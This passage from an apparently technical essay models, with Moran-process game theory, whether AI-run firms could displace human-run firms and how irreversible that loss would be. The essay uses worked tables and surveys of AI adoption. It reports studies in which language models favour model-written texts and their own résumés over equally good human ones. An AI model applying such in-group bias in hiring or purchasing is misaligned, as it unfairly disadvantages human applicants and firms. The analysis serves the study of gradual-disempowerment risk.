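This is a coordination game, since each type does better when it is common. In a very large industry, the two types earn the same when the share of AI-run firms, y, satisfies 1.2y + 0.9(1 − y) = 0.9y + 1.0(1 − y), which gives y = 25%. Selection favours AI-run firms above that share and human-run firms below it. In an industry of 20 firms, the two types would earn the same at 5.5 AI-run firms, slightly more than a quarter, because a firm doesn't deal with itself.

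A lone AI-run firm starts at a disadvantage of about 10%, and selection works against AI-run firms until there are six of them. The general formula still gives it a 5.7% chance of taking over, slightly better than the 5% for a firm with no advantage or disadvantage, because it needs luck for only a short stretch. After that, its advantage grows until AI-run firms are 32% fitter. A lone human-run firm in an otherwise AI-run industry has only a 1.0% chance of taking over.

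The size of the industry can reverse this result. With the same payoffs and 100 firms, selection favours AI-run firms only once there are 26 of them, and a single AI-run firm takes over with probability 0.7%, below the 1% expected under neutral drift.

Antal and Scheuring sort such games into five classes. They ask whether selection favours a lone firm of each type at its first step, and whether its chance of takeover is better than 1/N. With AI-run firms as the type that does better where the two differ, the classes are:

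| Selection favours a lone AI-run firm | Selection favours a lone human-run firm | Better than 1/N chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AI-run only |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| Yes | Yes | AI-run only |
| No | No | AI-run only |
| No | No | Neither |

The two rows in which selection favours a lone firm of either type are coexistence games, where extinction can take an extremely long time. The coordination example falls in the fourth row when there are 20 firms and in the fifth when there are 100, so a modeller who knows the payoffs but not the number of firms, N, can't tell whether selection favours a takeover.

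### Do AI systems prefer to deal with other AI systems?

A market is a coordination game only if AI-run firms earn more than human-run firms from AI-run partners, and human-run firms earn more than AI-run firms from human-run partners. A preference among AI systems for one another would satisfy only the first condition. If human-run partners in the example had no preference, an AI-run firm would earn 1.0 from them instead of 0.9. AI-run firms would then earn more than human-run firms at every mix, so the threshold that protects human-run firms would disappear, and a lone AI-run firm would take over with probability 9.5% instead of 5.7%.

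The best-known evidence for the first condition comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, whose authors include Jan Kulveit of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They showed language models two texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers swapped the order of each pair and ran it again, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. A small group of people made the same choices without knowing who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the AI texts, the results were:

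| Item | Models choosing the AI-written text | People choosing the AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because the AI-written texts may have been better. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the part of the preference that people don't share. This bias is large for products and modest for papers and films, and it disappears for films when the texts are by the older GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because they come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. They also don't settle whether the second condition holds, because people leaned towards human-written texts for products but towards AI-written ones for papers and films.

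*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines the *AI–AI bias* results for each pairing of writer and chooser. It finds that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. On that evidence, AI-run firms that use different systems would count as one type. The firms would split into several blocs if each model preferred only its own writing.

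Hiring shows a similar pattern, with more evidence that models favour their own work. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. After controls for quality, the major models' bias towards their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. When models compared their own résumés with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own over those of two rivals, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference.

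These biases may not last. Xu and colleagues cut models' preference for AI-written résumés over human-written ones by 17% to 63% with two simple measures: telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and letting several models vote.

A bigger problem for the coordination game is that these experiments test for bias based on who wrote a text, and a human-run firm can have AI write its texts. A bakery whose owner makes every main decision can still send AI-written offers to AI-run cafés. Then the bias costs human-run firms only the price of the writing tool, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They also raise a more serious possibility, which they call speculative, that AI-based firms keep the best models to themselves and gradually trade mostly with one another. Only in this second case would the bias clearly separate the two types of firm in the model.

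Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, come closer to the right question because they told models which adviser was human. Each model saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the true outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two advisers. One adviser was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials. Models from 2024 rated the human experts as more trustworthy but bet on the algorithm more often, choosing it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. In a January 2026 repeat with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, the models were much better at finding the stronger adviser, and their remaining lean towards algorithms was statistically borderline. They also now rated the algorithm as more trustworthy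 than the human more often than chance would predict. Because the models' preference changed this much in 18 months, it is a poor basis for a fixed payoff.

Bargaining experiments come closer to measuring a payoff. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Manning and colleagues (2025) compared 216 people with several language models in the same trading games. The models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted, while people's offers were rejected more often. Even so, groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total. The invented example, by contrast, assumes that two AI-run firms earn 20% more from each other than two human-run firms do.

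Advice from language models is another possible channel. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models repeatedly put AI-related options first when people ask for recommendations. Investors who followed such advice might copy AI-run firms more often, which would raise r at every mix of firms without creating a threshold.

The evidence makes it plausible that AI-run buyers will somewhat favour offers in the style of AI systems. It doesn't show that firms are in a coordination game, and none of it is precise enough to set the four payoffs.

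### AI-run firms that spare their own kind

*The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* analyses a type, called a "replacer", whose copies always displace members of the other type while any remain. A copy of an ordinary type displaces a random individual. The paper's natural examples include fungi that direct their attacks at genetically different neighbours.

A business equivalent might be an investor who owns several AI-run shops and opens new ones only where the local competitor is human-run. The investor has a reason not to compete with their own shops, so the AI systems don't need to conspire.

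The benefit depends on how many replacers there are. For a replacer with no fitness advantage, the odds of gaining a firm rather than losing one are (N − 1)/(N − i). Among 20 firms, this is 1 for a lone replacer, which therefore has no benefit at all at first, 1.9 for a group of ten and 19 for a group of 19. The paper's exact formula gives these chances of takeover for a lone AI-run firm:

| r | Ordinary AI-run firm | Replacer |
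|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 16.3% |
| 1.1 | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% |

A type gains most from not replacing its own kind when it has few other advantages. A replacer that is 25% less fit than human-run firms has about the same chance of eliminating them as an ordinary type that is as fit as they are. In very large industries, the gain disappears for types with r above 1, because their chance tends to 1 − 1/r with or without this behaviour.

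The effect on a lone human-run firm's chance of taking over is far larger. Against 19 replacers with no fitness advantage, its chance of displacing them all is about 1 in 100 million, compared with 1 in 20 against ordinary firms, because almost every copy the replacers make replaces one of the few human-run firms. The paper notes that the process closely resembles a game in which replacers earn the same from everyone but ordinary types earn nothing from replacers. AI-run firms that sold to human-run firms but bought nothing from them could therefore have much the same effect as owners who spare their own shops.

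The rule assumes that a replacer can always find a human-run firm to replace. That is probably too strong for most industries, because many new shops compete with whoever is nearby. If replacers avoided AI-run firms only some of the time, the results would fall between the two columns.

### Certain winners and uncertain advantages

The type of firm that wins in a deterministic model is not certain to win in a real industry. In the coordination example with infinitely many firms, AI-run firms die out if they start below 25% of the industry and take over if they start above it. In the 20-firm industry, AI-run firms have a 19% chance of taking over when they start with three firms (15%), and a 31% chance of dying out when they start with ten (50%). Altrock and Traulsen explain that under the usual rules the outcome becomes certain only if the population is infinitely large or selection is infinitely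 strong, and an industry of 20 firms with modest differences in profit meets neither condition.

Another error is to treat r as a known quantity. This table gives the chance that human-run firms die out, first when the industry starts with one AI-run firm and then when it starts evenly split:

| r | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9% / 37% | 1.5% / 26% | 0.0003% / 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% / 50% | 5% / 50% | 1% / 50% |
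| 1.1 | 14.8% / 62% | 10.7% / 72% | 9.1% / 99.2% |
| 1.5 | 33.9% / 88% | 33.3% / 98.3% | 33.3% / over 99.99% |

When r is above 1, the chance that a lone AI-run firm eventually replaces all the human-run firms hardly depends on the size of the industry beyond about 20 firms, but size matters a great deal if the industry starts evenly split between the two types. In an evenly split industry of 100 firms, raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the probability that human-run firms die out from almost zero to almost one, so a confident forecast requires confidence about whether r is above or below 1.

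A modeller who is unsure of r should calculate the probability of extinction for each plausible value and then average the results, because putting a single best guess into the formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.3. In the 20-firm industry, the chance of extinction from an even split is then 60%, the average of 26% and 93%. Using the average r of 1.1 overstates it at 72%. If the industry starts with only one AI-run firm, the correct figure is 12.4%, and using the average r gives 10.7%.

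The meaning of r also depends on the replacement rule. Altrock and Traulsen introduce a version in which selection acts on closures as well as on copying. If the chance of closing is proportional to 1/r, the odds at each step become r² instead of r. With r at 1.1, a lone AI-run firm then takes over with probability 17.7%, and the chance that human-run firms die out from an even split rises from 72% to 87%. An estimate of r from data on both openings and closures would count the advantage twice if the modeller used it in this version without adjustment.

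A small advantage would be very hard to estimate by watching the industry itself. With r at 1.1, AI-run firms gain in 52.4% of the replacements that change their number, compared with 50% if there is no advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, an observer would need about 3,500 such changes. At two replacements a year, an industry of 20 firms would take more than 3,000 years to produce them. Detecting an advantage of 50% would take only about 200 changes, which an observer could collect from a few dozen similar industries within a decade or so, provided that r is the same in all of them.

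## Calculating how long extinction takes

Human-run firms that are almost certain to die out might last another three years or another two centuries. The Moran process measures time in replacements, so a modeller calculates the average number of replacements until extinction and divides it by the number of replacements per year.

### Two kinds of average

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculate both the fixation time, which averages only successful takeovers, and the average time until either type has won. When one type starts with a single firm out of N and has no advantage, the fixation time is N(N − 1) replacements, and the average time until either type has won is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) replacements. In the 20-firm industry, these are 380 and about 71 replacements.

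| Average number of replacements | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI-run firms take over, starting with one (failures left out) | 380 | 362 | 233 |
| Until either type has won, starting with one AI-run firm | 71 | 83 | 95 |
| Until either type has won, starting from an even split | 268 | 252 | 151 |

As the advantage of AI-run firms grows, the time in the first row falls, but the average in the second row rises because the larger advantage prevents some of the early failures. Mistaking the second row for the fixation time would therefore give the false impression that fitter AI-run firms take over more slowly.

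An advantage of 10% doubles a lone AI-run firm's chance of taking over, but it shortens the takeover by only 5%. Altrock and Traulsen show that when differences in fitness are small, a constant advantage has almost no effect on the time a takeover takes (the fixation time), which depends instead on how the advantage changes as the type spreads. If the advantage shrinks as AI-run firms become common, their takeover can be slower than with no advantage.

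Individual runs also differ widely. When neither type of firm has an advantage, the fixation time averages 380 replacements with a standard deviation of about 214, so giving a single extinction date would be misleading even if the modeller knew r exactly.

### The exact formula

Antal and Scheuring give an exact formula for the fixation time. It uses the quantities q(k) from their formula for the fixation probability. Write s(a, b) for the sum q(a) + … + q(b), and gain(n) for the chance that the next replacement adds an AI-run firm when there are n of them. The fixation time is then the sum, for n from 1 to N − 1, of

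s(0, n − 1) × s(n, N − 1) / [gain(n) × q(n) × s(0, N − 1)]

Each term is the average number of replacements that the industry spends with exactly n AI-run firms before the takeover. In the four-firm industry with r at 1.5, q(0) to q(3) are 1, 0.667, 0.444 and 0.296, which add up to 2.407, and gain(1) is 0.25. The first term is 1 × 1.407 / (0.25 × 0.667 × 2.407), or 3.5 replacements with one AI-run firm. The industry spends another 3.8 with two and 4.3 with three. The total is 11.6, compared with 12 if there were no advantage.

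The formula gives the same average takeover time for a lone human-run firm as for a lone AI-run firm. With r at 1.1, a lone human-run firm among 19 AI-run firms has less than a 2% chance of taking over, but when it does, it takes 362 replacements on average, just as a lone AI-run firm would. Antal and Scheuring prove this by reading runs backwards. Any run in which one AI-run firm grows to 20 becomes, in reverse, a run of the same length in which one human-run firm grows to 20. The probabilities of the two runs differ by a factor that is the same for every such pair, so long and short runs occur in the same proportions for both types.

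The formula also covers fitness that depends on the mix of firms. In the earlier coordination example, where selection works against AI-run firms until there are six of them, a takeover from one firm takes 307 replacements, compared with 380 in the neutral case. A lone AI-run firm that gets through the unfavourable stretch has to do so quickly, and selection then speeds up the rest of the takeover. Antal and Scheuring tested about 50,000 random sets of payoffs for each population size from 2 to 100. Whenever selection worked against a lone firm of either type, the takeover was at least as fast as in the neutral case. They conjectured that this always holds but did not prove it.

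### A shortcut that fails for small industries

For very large populations, Antal and Scheuring derive a much simpler approximation. With constant fitness it becomes

(r + 1)/(r − 1) × N × ln N

It is tempting to use this for any industry, but with r at 1.1 it is badly wrong for small ones:

| Number of firms | Exact fixation time | Large-population formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 362 | 1,258 |
| 100 | about 5,600 | 9,671 |
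| 1,000 | about 107,000 | 145,000 |

The reason becomes visible when the exact formula is simplified for constant fitness:

N × (r + 1)/(r − 1) × the sum, for n from 1 to N − 1, of (1 − r^−n)(1 − r^−(N − n)) / [n × (1 − r^−N)]

The large-population formula has ln N in place of this sum. With 20 firms and r at 1.1, ln N is 3.0 but the sum is 0.86, because a 10% advantage has little effect in such a small population. With r at 1.5 the error is smaller, and the formula gives 300 replacements where the exact answer is 233. Antal and Scheuring warn that the approximation can converge slowly. Comparing the result with N(N − 1), which is 380 for 20 firms, would catch the worst errors, because a constant advantage should never make a takeover slower than that. The formula's answer for 100 firms passes this check but is still 70% too high, so it is safer to calculate the exact sum, which a computer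 can do almost instantly.

### From replacements to years

If firms are replaced only when they close, the official exit rate determines how often replacements happen. At 10% a year, an industry of 20 firms has two replacements a year. A takeover then takes 116 years on average if r is 1.5, and 181 years if r is 1.1.

Ten per cent is close to the actual business death rate in Europe. The UK's rate fell from 9.9% in 2024 to 9.4% in 2025, the lowest since 2006 (Ingham, 2026, *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*). The EU's rate was 9.2% in 2024, ranging from 3.9% in Greece to 29.2% in Estonia (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU business landscape sees more start-ups than closures in 2024*, citing Eurostat). Rates also differ by industry, and in the Office for National Statistics' 2024 figures for the UK they ranged from 6.2% in property to 16.5% in transport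 and storage.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports a closure rate of 3.0% to 3.3% a quarter in the year to June 2025, or about 13% over the year. The rate counts establishments, which are single places of business, so it includes branches closed by firms that are still operating.

Applied to the 20-firm industry, these rates give the following times, rounded to the nearest ten years:

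| Source of the exit rate | Exits a year | Years to takeover, r = 1.1 | Years to takeover, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK property | 6.2% | 290 | 190 |
| EU, all industries | 9.2% | 200 | 130 |
| UK, all industries | 9.4% | 190 | 120 |
| US establishments | 13% | 140 | 90 |
| UK transport and storage | 16.5% | 110 | 70 |

Beyond a certain point, raising r does little to speed up extinction. Suppose the advantage is so great that every new firm is AI-run. The 19 human-run firms still have to close, and as they become rarer, a growing share of closures are of AI-run firms. Extinction then takes 71 replacements on average (the same sum as in the neutral case above, by coincidence), or about 35 years at two a year. It could happen faster only if human-run firms closed much more often than firms do now. That could happen in a price war, and the official closure rates come from years when AI-run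 firms hardly existed.

Large firms almost never close. In the year to March 2026, US firms with 250 or more employees lost about 18,000 of their roughly 75 million jobs when whole firms closed, according to the Bureau's figures. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, closures eliminated 2.5% to 2.7% of jobs every quarter. The figure for large firms somewhat understates their exits, since many shrink or merge before they disappear. Even so, a model in which large firms become AI-run only by dying and being replaced would predict that they stay under human management for a very long time.

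Conversion has no such limit. If each of the 20 firms holds a quarterly review of how it is run, and each review counts as one replacement, there are 80 replacements a year. A takeover then takes about three years with r at 1.5 and four and a half with r at 1.1. The time also depends on the replacement rule. Altrock and Traulsen find that the neutral fixation time under Fermi imitation is 2N(N − 1), twice that of the Moran process, because a firm that sees no difference switches only half the time. At 80 reviews a year, a neutral takeover takes nine and a half years under Fermi imitation and just under five under the Moran process.

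A fast extinction of human-run firms would therefore have to come mainly from existing firms changing how they are run. It might not show up in business closures, the obvious statistic to watch, because an industry could lose all its human-run firms in a few years while its exit rate stayed at 10%.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

No official survey counts AI-run firms. The nearest statistics measure whether firms use AI at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months.

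These expectations deserve some weight because they have become more accurate. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares expected with actual use. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were.

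Growth since early 2025 is harder to interpret. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched that. But in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. Some of the apparent doubling may come from the broader question.

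Firms that use AI are also still far from being run by it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed more detailed questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% of firms used AI. Of these, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

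The survey answer closest to the definition of an AI-run firm is using AI for strategy and business development. Of the firms that use AI, 45% gave this answer, which is about 8% of all firms. The survey doesn't show whether AI made any decisions in those firms or only helped prepare presentations. The share of firms that are AI-run is presumably far smaller.

AI adoption is further along among large firms. Firms that use AI account for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and half or more of the very large firms in information, finance and professional services use it. Very large firms almost never close, so if they become AI-run, it will be by conversion.

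The three-year figure looks fast compared with these data. Firms expected the share using AI to rise from about 18% in April 2026 to 22% by the autumn. At that rate, about eight percentage points a year, it would take about ten years for every firm to use AI at all. A linear forecast is crude for a technology improving this quickly, and a firm that already uses AI in many functions might hand over its main decisions in a single board meeting. Still, the surveys give no sign that firms currently reconsider every quarter whether people or AI should run them.

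Conversion can also happen gradually inside a firm. Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2018), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, model a decision-maker's mind as a finite population of ideas, in which successful ideas displace less successful ones. An idea can die out while the decision-maker carries on. A company's decision-making habits might form a similar population, and human judgement could disappear from it one habit at a time without the company closing or formally changing its management. In their model, forgetting and weak preferences favour rare ideas, much as mutation would, but an idea that has lost its last copy doesn't return.

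### When each type does better when rare

So far, one type has been fitter at every mix, or each has been fitter when common. Human-run firms could last much longer in a coexistence game, where each type does better when it is rare. Suppose that some customers and suppliers want what AI-run firms are bad at, such as personal attention, and will pay extra for it when few firms offer it. The payoffs below are again invented:

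| | From an AI-run partner | From a human-run partner |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run firm earns | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Human-run firm earns | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A lone AI-run firm earns 1.3 while its human-run rivals earn about 1.0, so AI-run firms spread at first. Once they are common, the few remaining human-run firms earn more. If y is the share of AI-run firms, the two types earn the same when 1.0y + 1.3(1 − y) = 1.1y + 1.0(1 − y), which gives y = 75%. Human-run firms therefore tend towards a quarter of the industry, or five firms out of 20.

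In a model with infinitely many firms, human-run firms would keep their 25% share forever. In a finite industry, chance eventually eliminates one of the types. Antal and Scheuring show that the time this takes grows exponentially with N. For these payoffs, the exponential factor is e^(0.0118 × N), where 0.0118 measures how strongly selection resists the decline of human-run firms from 25% to zero. The next table gives this factor and the average time until one type is gone, starting from the 25% balance. The neutral column gives the average time from the same starting mix when there are no fitness differences.

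| Firms | Exponential factor | Replacements until one type is gone | The same, neutral case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 250 | 215 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 7,800 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 135,000 | about 1.1 billion | 560,000 |

With 20 firms, the niche extends the coexistence of the two types by only about a sixth, and the human-run firms disappear in 87% of runs. If firms reviewed their management quarterly, extinction would take about three years. With 1,000 firms, the niche makes extinction take roughly 2,000 times as long. Even if every firm reviewed its management each quarter, the average would be about 270,000 years.

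The size of random fluctuations explains the difference. At the balance point, the niche holds 0.25 × N human-run firms, and that number typically fluctuates by about 1.6 × √N. In a population of 20 firms, the niche holds five and the typical fluctuation is seven, which is enough to eliminate the human-run firms. With 100 firms, the niche holds 25 and the fluctuation is 16. With 1,000, the niche holds 250 and the fluctuation is 52.

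N includes only firms that can replace one another. A town whose 20 bakeries never copy outsiders has only the weak protection shown in the first row, even if the country has thousands of human-run bakeries. Laws or subsidies that reserve places for human-run firms work differently because they can prevent the last one from being replaced at all.

### Long survival with an absorbing state

When a population is certain to lose one type, but not for a very long time, the quasi-stationary distribution describes it in the meantime. This distribution gives the probability of each mix of firms, given that both types still exist, once the process has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. In the 1,000-firm industry, it peaks at around 250 human-run firms, and their share stays between about 15% and 35% nearly all the time.

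Once an industry has settled into this distribution, the chance of extinction at each replacement is constant. For the 1,000 firms, it is about one in 1.1 billion. At 100 replacements a year, which is a 10% exit rate, human-run firms have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of dying out in any given century. As long as they survive, that chance stays the same from one century to the next, and their share doesn't gradually decline. A share that has held steady for decades therefore doesn't by itself show that the type is safe. The fluctuations around that share and the number of firms are better evidence.

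A risk that small is negligible in practice, even though the all-AI state is absorbing, but the calculation assumes that payoffs stay fixed for millions of years. If AI-run firms learned to provide some of the personal attention, and a human-run firm earned 1.05 from an AI-run partner instead of 1.1, the human-run share would settle at 14% instead of 25%. The exponential factor for 1,000 firms would fall from 135,000 to 32. If the human-run firm earned only 1.0, the niche would disappear. A change in what customers will pay for is therefore a much greater danger to a large niche than chance.

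## Allowing re-entry and measuring irreversibility

If the re-entry rate is above zero, human-run firms can return after the last one has gone, so extinction is no longer permanent by assumption. How long extinction lasts depends on how often someone founds a new human-run firm and how often such a firm takes over.

### Reducing the industry to two states

The 20-firm industry has 21 possible states, one for each number of AI-run firms from 0 to 20. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that when missing types appear rarely enough, a modeller can keep only the uniform states, which here are the all-human and all-AI industries. The chance of a jump from one to the other is the chance that a single firm of the missing type appears, multiplied by its fixation probability.

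The reduction works because a newcomer to a uniform population dies out or takes over long before the next one arrives, as *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) explains. In the all-AI industry with r at 1.1 and μ at 0.001, an average of 1,000 replacements pass before a newcomer arrives. The contest that follows lasts an average of 58 replacements, whichever type wins.

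Veller and Hayward also give two conditions for using the method. Without mutation, a type that has disappeared must not reappear, and any type still present must have some chance of increasing in number. The Moran process and Fermi imitation meet both conditions. Introspection fails the first because it has no absorbing states.

### The return time

In an all-AI industry, each replacement produces a human-run firm with probability μ, and that firm takes over with probability φ_H. It therefore takes 1/φ_H foundings on average, spaced 1/μ replacements apart:

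return time ≈ 1 / (μ × φ_H), where φ_H = (r − 1) / (r^N − 1)

With r at 1.1, φ_H is 1.75%, so it takes about 57 foundings and 57,000 replacements. With r at 1.5, it takes about 6,600 foundings and 6.6 million replacements.

Suppose the advantage reverses after the last human-run firm has gone, perhaps because computing becomes expensive or customers lose trust in AI. Human-run firms then have a fitness of 1.1 and AI-run firms a fitness of 1. A lone human-run firm takes over with probability 10.7%, and the return still takes about 9,400 replacements.

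| Fitter type after the extinction | Chance that one human-run firm takes over | Return time (replacements) | Years at 80 replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run, by 50% | 0.015% | 6.6 million | 83,000 |
| AI-run, by 10% | 1.75% | 57,000 | 720 |
| Neither | 5% | 20,000 | 250 |
| Human-run, by 10% | 10.7% | 9,400 | 117 |
| Human-run, by 50% | 33.3% | 3,000 | 37 |

The industry will therefore probably stay all-AI for generations, even if the advantage that let AI-run firms take over disappears or becomes a disadvantage. The last column assumes that every firm reviews its management each quarter. At two replacements a year instead, the return in the fourth row would take about 4,700 years. No advantage for human-run firms can bring the return time below 1,000 replacements, because someone first has to found a human-run firm.

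The asymmetry comes from the gap between the two entry rates, not from AI as such. If founders started AI-run firms in an all-human industry as rarely as they start human-run firms in an all-AI one, AI-run firms with a 10% advantage would also need about 9,400 replacements to take over. If someone founded a new AI-run firm as soon as the previous one had failed, the takeover would need about 780 replacements, or ten years at 80 a year. The entry rate for human-run firms, μ, may be very low once founding one means rebuilding lost skills.

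### How rare re-entry has to be

The formula for the return time ignores the time that the contests take. If t is the average length of a contest that starts with one human-run firm, the exact return time is

(1/μ + t) / φ_H

With μ at 0.001, this raises the 57,000 replacements to 60,600 and the 9,400 to 10,100, which hardly matters, but the error becomes serious at higher re-entry rates. The next table is for an AI advantage of 10%.

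| Re-entry rate μ | Return time, simple formula | Return time, exact | Share of the wait in which both types are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 573,000 | 576,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 57,300 | 60,600 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 5,700 | 9,000 | 37% |
| 0.017 | 3,400 | 6,700 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 570 | 3,900 | 85% |

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, give a general condition. For every game except a coexistence game, the two-state reduction is accurate if μ is well below 1/(N ln N), which is 0.017 for 20 firms. The length of a takeover grows at the same rate as N ln N, so the condition means that one contest should be over before the next newcomer arrives. At 0.017, the average wait for a newcomer is 59 replacements and the average contest takes 58. The industry is then mixed half the time, so treating it as either all-human or all-AI is no longer accurate.

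Even the exact formula holds only if nobody founds a human-run firm from scratch while others survive. If someone does, a second firm can arrive while the first could still fail, and the fixation probability of a lone firm no longer gives the right answer.

Frequent entry can remove the lock-in altogether. DeVille and Galiardi (2015), in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, studied coordination games in which every newcomer has a fixed chance of differing from the member it copies. When that chance is small, a large population settles into one of two mixtures, each dominated by one type, and switches between them only after very long periods. In one example, the formulas for an infinite population give these two mixtures only when the chance is below 8.6%. Above 8.6%, the population moves to an even mixture of the two types from any starting point.

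Coexistence games need far rarer entry, because both types can persist almost indefinitely once they are established. Wu and colleagues show that μ must then be below roughly e^−N / √N, or about 5 in 10 billion for 20 members. This bound assumes strong selection. Selection was weak in the earlier example of a niche for human-run firms, where 20 firms that started at the balance point lost one type after about 250 replacements. A μ well below 1/250 should therefore be low enough in that case. With 1,000 firms, the same niche kept both types going for 1.1 billion replacements, so the two-state picture would be useless at any realistic μ.

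### The probability of no return

An average return time says little about what will happen within a period that anyone plans for. A better figure to report is the probability that no return begins within a stated horizon. Each replacement has a chance μ × φ_H of starting a successful return, so after T replacements the probability that none has started is

(1 − μ × φ_H)^T ≈ exp(−T × μ × φ_H)

Lessard (2024), in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, gives the mathematical justification. If time is measured in units of 1/μ, then as μ approaches zero the process becomes a continuous-time process that jumps between uniform states, with exponentially distributed waits between jumps.

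Take the reversed case, in which human-run firms are 10% fitter, with 80 replacements a year and a horizon of 30 years. T is 2,400, the exponent is −2,400 × 0.001 × 0.107 = −0.26, and the probability of no return is 0.77. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Fitter type after the extinction | No return in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run, by 50% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
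| AI-run, by 10% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 87% |
| Neither | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| Human-run, by 10% | 92% | 77% | 43% |
| Human-run, by 50% | 77% | 45% | 7% |

The formula dates a return to the founding of the firm whose type later takes over. If the takeover must also finish within the 30 years, the probability of no return in the reversed case rises from 0.77 to about 0.81.

Return times vary widely around the average. In the reversed case the average is 117 years, but a successful return has a 10% chance of beginning within 12 years and a 50% chance of beginning within 81. The table also covers a temporary setback for AI, in which AI-run firms are 10% less fit for ten years and then recover. A successful return would have only an 8% chance of beginning in that window, and some of those returns would stall when the advantage switched back.

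Because μ is a chance per replacement, the modeller has to set it together with the number of replacements a year. With μ at 0.001 and 80 replacements a year, a new human-run firm appears in an all-AI industry every 12.5 years on average. With two replacements a year, one appears every 500 years. If firms review their management more often but founders are no more active, the modeller has to lower μ in proportion. With one founding every 500 years, the 30-year probability of no return in the reversed case is 99.4%, regardless of how often the existing firms hold reviews. Combining a μ estimated for one replacement rate with a different replacement rate could make a loss that is almost certain to last 30 years look fairly easy to reverse.

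### Is anything irreversible if μ is above zero?

A mathematician could object that replacement is no longer irreversible once the model allows re-entry, because human-run firms return with probability 1 if μ stays above zero, whatever the value of r.

Human-run firms are certain to return only over unlimited time. Their return is as certain with r at 1.5 as with r at 1.1, but with r at 1.5 the average wait is 83,000 years at 80 replacements a year, which is too long to call the industry recoverable. Likewise, extinction was certain in the niche of 1,000 firms but took hundreds of thousands of years, so that niche shouldn't be called doomed.

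Whether the loss counts as irreversible depends on the time horizon, even for the same industry and the same μ. In the reversed case, the loss has a 92% chance of lasting ten years, but there is a 57% chance that a successful return begins within a century. Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "effectively irreversible" becomes testable once it specifies a number of years and a probability, such as a 95% chance of no return within 30 years. With μ at 0.001, the industry with an AI advantage of 10% just meets that standard, and the reversed case falls well short of it.

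The model doesn't determine the horizon, which depends on a judgement about what matters. Thirty years is a natural choice for skilled trades because the people who once ran such firms would retire in roughly that time. But the assumption that μ stays constant is less plausible over that period, since μ may well fall as those people retire.

### Long-run shares

Much of the theoretical literature reports another quantity, the share of time that a population spends in each state in the long run. This calculation needs a second entry rate, the chance per replacement that an AI-run firm appears in an all-human industry. With μ_H and μ_A for the two entry rates, and φ_H and φ_A for the two fixation probabilities, Fudenberg and Imhof's method gives

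share of time all-human = μ_H × φ_H / (μ_H × φ_H + μ_A × φ_A)

With r at 1.1 and equal entry rates, the 20-firm industry is all-human 14% of the time. That share falls to 1.6% if human-run entry is ten times rarer. If human-run firms are instead 10% fitter, the share is 86% with equal entry rates and 38% when human-run entry is ten times rarer, so a tenfold difference in entry rates can outweigh a moderate advantage in fitness.

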